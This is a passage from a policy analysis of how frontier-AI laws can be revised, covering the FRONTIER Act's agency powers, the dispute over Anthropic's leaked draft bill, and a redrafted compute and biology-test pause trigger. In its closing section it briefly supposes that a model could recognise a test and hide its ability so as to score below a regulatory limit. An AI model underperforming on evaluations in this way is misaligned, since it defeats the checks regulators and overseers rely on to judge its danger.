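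Frequent updates would also reduce legal certainty for developers, which is also an objection to yearly changes in the EU's threshold. A delay before each change gives developers time to plan, but a long delay is dangerous if the evidence points to more risk.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that a regulator could easily keep technical criteria for models up to date. They would apply the law to large AI developers instead, as financial regulation often applies to companies whose products change quickly. A trigger based on a company's size or spending would not go out of date each time training methods improved, but it could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

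### What the FRONTIER Act would let an agency change

The main federal bill with such an agency is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. The sponsors' text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write and update the rules, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

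| What can change | When | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum contents of company frameworks** | Review at least once a year | The agency can tighten or loosen them after public comment |
| **Thresholds for compute, revenue and spending** | Review at least every two years, with published reasons | The agency can only raise them, with at least 180 days' delay |
| **Emergency orders to stop or restrict a model** | A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, a final one after 90 | Renewal of a final order requires a new finding based on current facts |

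The thresholds can therefore move only towards covering fewer models and companies, which makes the rules easier to loosen than to tighten. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill as introduced, also describes a power to raise the thresholds. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

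The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. If researchers found that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, neither the agency nor a state could extend these duties to the developers of those models.

The emergency orders have better revision terms. Each order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must end it once they are met. The Secretary must also end it if the model would pose no imminent catastrophic risk without the order. Under this wording, a period without incidents while the model is switched off does not count as proof of safety. A developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

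If the evidence remains unresolved, though, the order lapses. Ninety days is short for a laboratory study of biological risk. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law has a similar default. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, it would let developers release a model if the government had not finished evaluating it in time. Such a default protects companies from a slow agency, but it also allows models to be released before their evaluation is finished when the agency has too few staff.

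The bill also provides for licensed outside assessors, who would report on the largest developers at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier finding that a developer was managing its risks acceptably, the assessor would have to report this within seven days. The agency could revoke an assessor's licence if advances in technology made the assessor's methods obsolete.

These terms would keep the tests up to date, but the standard behind them accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the expected benefits grew, an assessor could therefore approve a model it had previously faulted, even though the danger was unchanged. Separate findings on danger and benefit would let the public see which had changed.

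An agency with these powers also needs staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorises no funds for the new office and gives it no hiring authority and very little power to charge fees. The office would still have to write its main rules within 180 days. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office already has more than 125 employees and that a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission. Staff alone are not enough, however, because the Commission has not updated its compute threshold despite having these resources.

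### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI compared it with the FRONTIER Act and called the power to make rules "very strong in FRONTIER, almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his comments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls the same power "narrow".

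The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. Bullock expects that the evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding checks.

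The draft seems to depart from Anthropic's earlier statements. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as needed. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) recommended that an agency review which developers the law covers at least once a year. The framework was more cautious about wider rulemaking, saying it could "potentially" play a role if there were safeguards against too much discretion.

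Anthropic has reason to fear that discretion. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock, who finds the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, accepts that someone who takes safety seriously but distrusts the president might limit both the rulemaking and the emergency powers. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, thinks the bill would protect people less than existing law does, partly because it would override state laws and limit what state courts can do.

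Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's answers to four criticisms, which concerned state laws, the power to block models, the size of the harm required, and whether the company had learned from the summer's incidents. Cimino accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and he promised clearer wording on state laws. None of the four criticisms was about the near absence of rulemaking.

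Fear of political abuse is a better argument against a broad emergency power than against rulemaking. A president could use an emergency order to punish one company, but a rule normally applies to every developer in the same position, requires public comment and can be challenged in court. If a federal law overrides the states and gives no agency much power to revise it, only Congress can correct it. The draft was still an early, private document in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so Anthropic may yet give an agency that power.

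### A fixed pause trigger, redrafted

Suppose a law contains this pause trigger: "No developer may train or release a model that uses more than 10^26 operations of training compute until it has adequate safeguards against biological weapons." The trigger omits what the legislators believed about the danger, who judges the safeguards and what would end the rule. A better version could read as follows.

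| Part | Redrafted term |
|---|---|
| **Premise** | Advanced models can at least double the success rate of people with basic scientific training at the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon. Safeguards can prevent this. |
| **Trigger** | A model uses more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or exceeds a score on the agency's biology tests. |
| **Duty** | The developer stops training and releasing the model until an assessor chosen by the agency confirms that its safeguards block this help and its security protects the weights. |
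| **Review date** | Every 12 months, and within 30 days of a serious incident or major study. |
| **Evidence for lifting** | Two independent trials, using models without safeguards, each rule out a doubling of the success rate. The pause then ends for all models that score no higher than those tested. A developer can also free a single model by showing that it cannot give this help. |
| **Decision-maker** | The agency can lower the test score or the compute figure alone for six months. It needs the consent of an independent scientific panel to make the change last or to loosen the rule. Both consider only evidence about risk and publish their reasons. |
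| **Default** | If the evidence is still unresolved after two annual reviews, training may resume under strong security. Release still requires confirmed safeguards. |

The condition for lifting has to be achievable. Suppose 6 percent of participants succeed without AI, roughly the rate in the 2026 trial of novices. A trial then has to rule out an increase of 6 percentage points. For a 95 percent confidence interval and a four-in-five chance of passing if AI gives no help at all, each of its two groups needs about

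(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.06² ≈ 246 people.

That makes about 490 people in all, roughly three times as many as in the 2026 trial. A small change in the law's wording, requiring researchers to rule out an increase of one percentage point, would raise the total to about 17,700 and could make a temporary pause permanent.

If the danger turns out to be smaller than legislators believed, the original trigger stays in force until they amend it. The redraft allows the pause to end without a new law, but even if the models are harmless, the chance that both trials succeed is only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Legislators could require only one trial, but then a single mistaken or biased study would be enough to lift the pause.

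If smaller models turn out to be dangerous, the agency can lower the test score at once and has six months to persuade the panel. But the redraft doesn't cover dangers outside its premise, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Widening it to cover any serious danger would leave it without a testable premise. A separate emergency power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is a better way to cover unexpected dangers while legislators write a new rule.

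Compute may also stop identifying dangerous models even if the danger stays the same. The biology score would catch a small model that had learned from a large one, and the agency could run its tests with as much computation as a determined user could afford. This part of the redraft depends on reliable tests. A model that recognises a test and hides its ability could score below the limit, so the agency would need to look for signs of hidden ability and change its tests often.

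Inconclusive evidence is the hardest case. The redraft lets training resume after two years, because strong security reduces the risk from a model that nobody outside the company can use, and researchers may need newer models to settle the question. It keeps the limit on release, because two years without an answer would not show that the danger is small. A developer that could not build good enough safeguards might therefore be unable to release its model for many years. It would probably argue that less careful rivals were overtaking it. The agency could not lift the pause for that reason, but legislators could, by openly voting to accept the risk.
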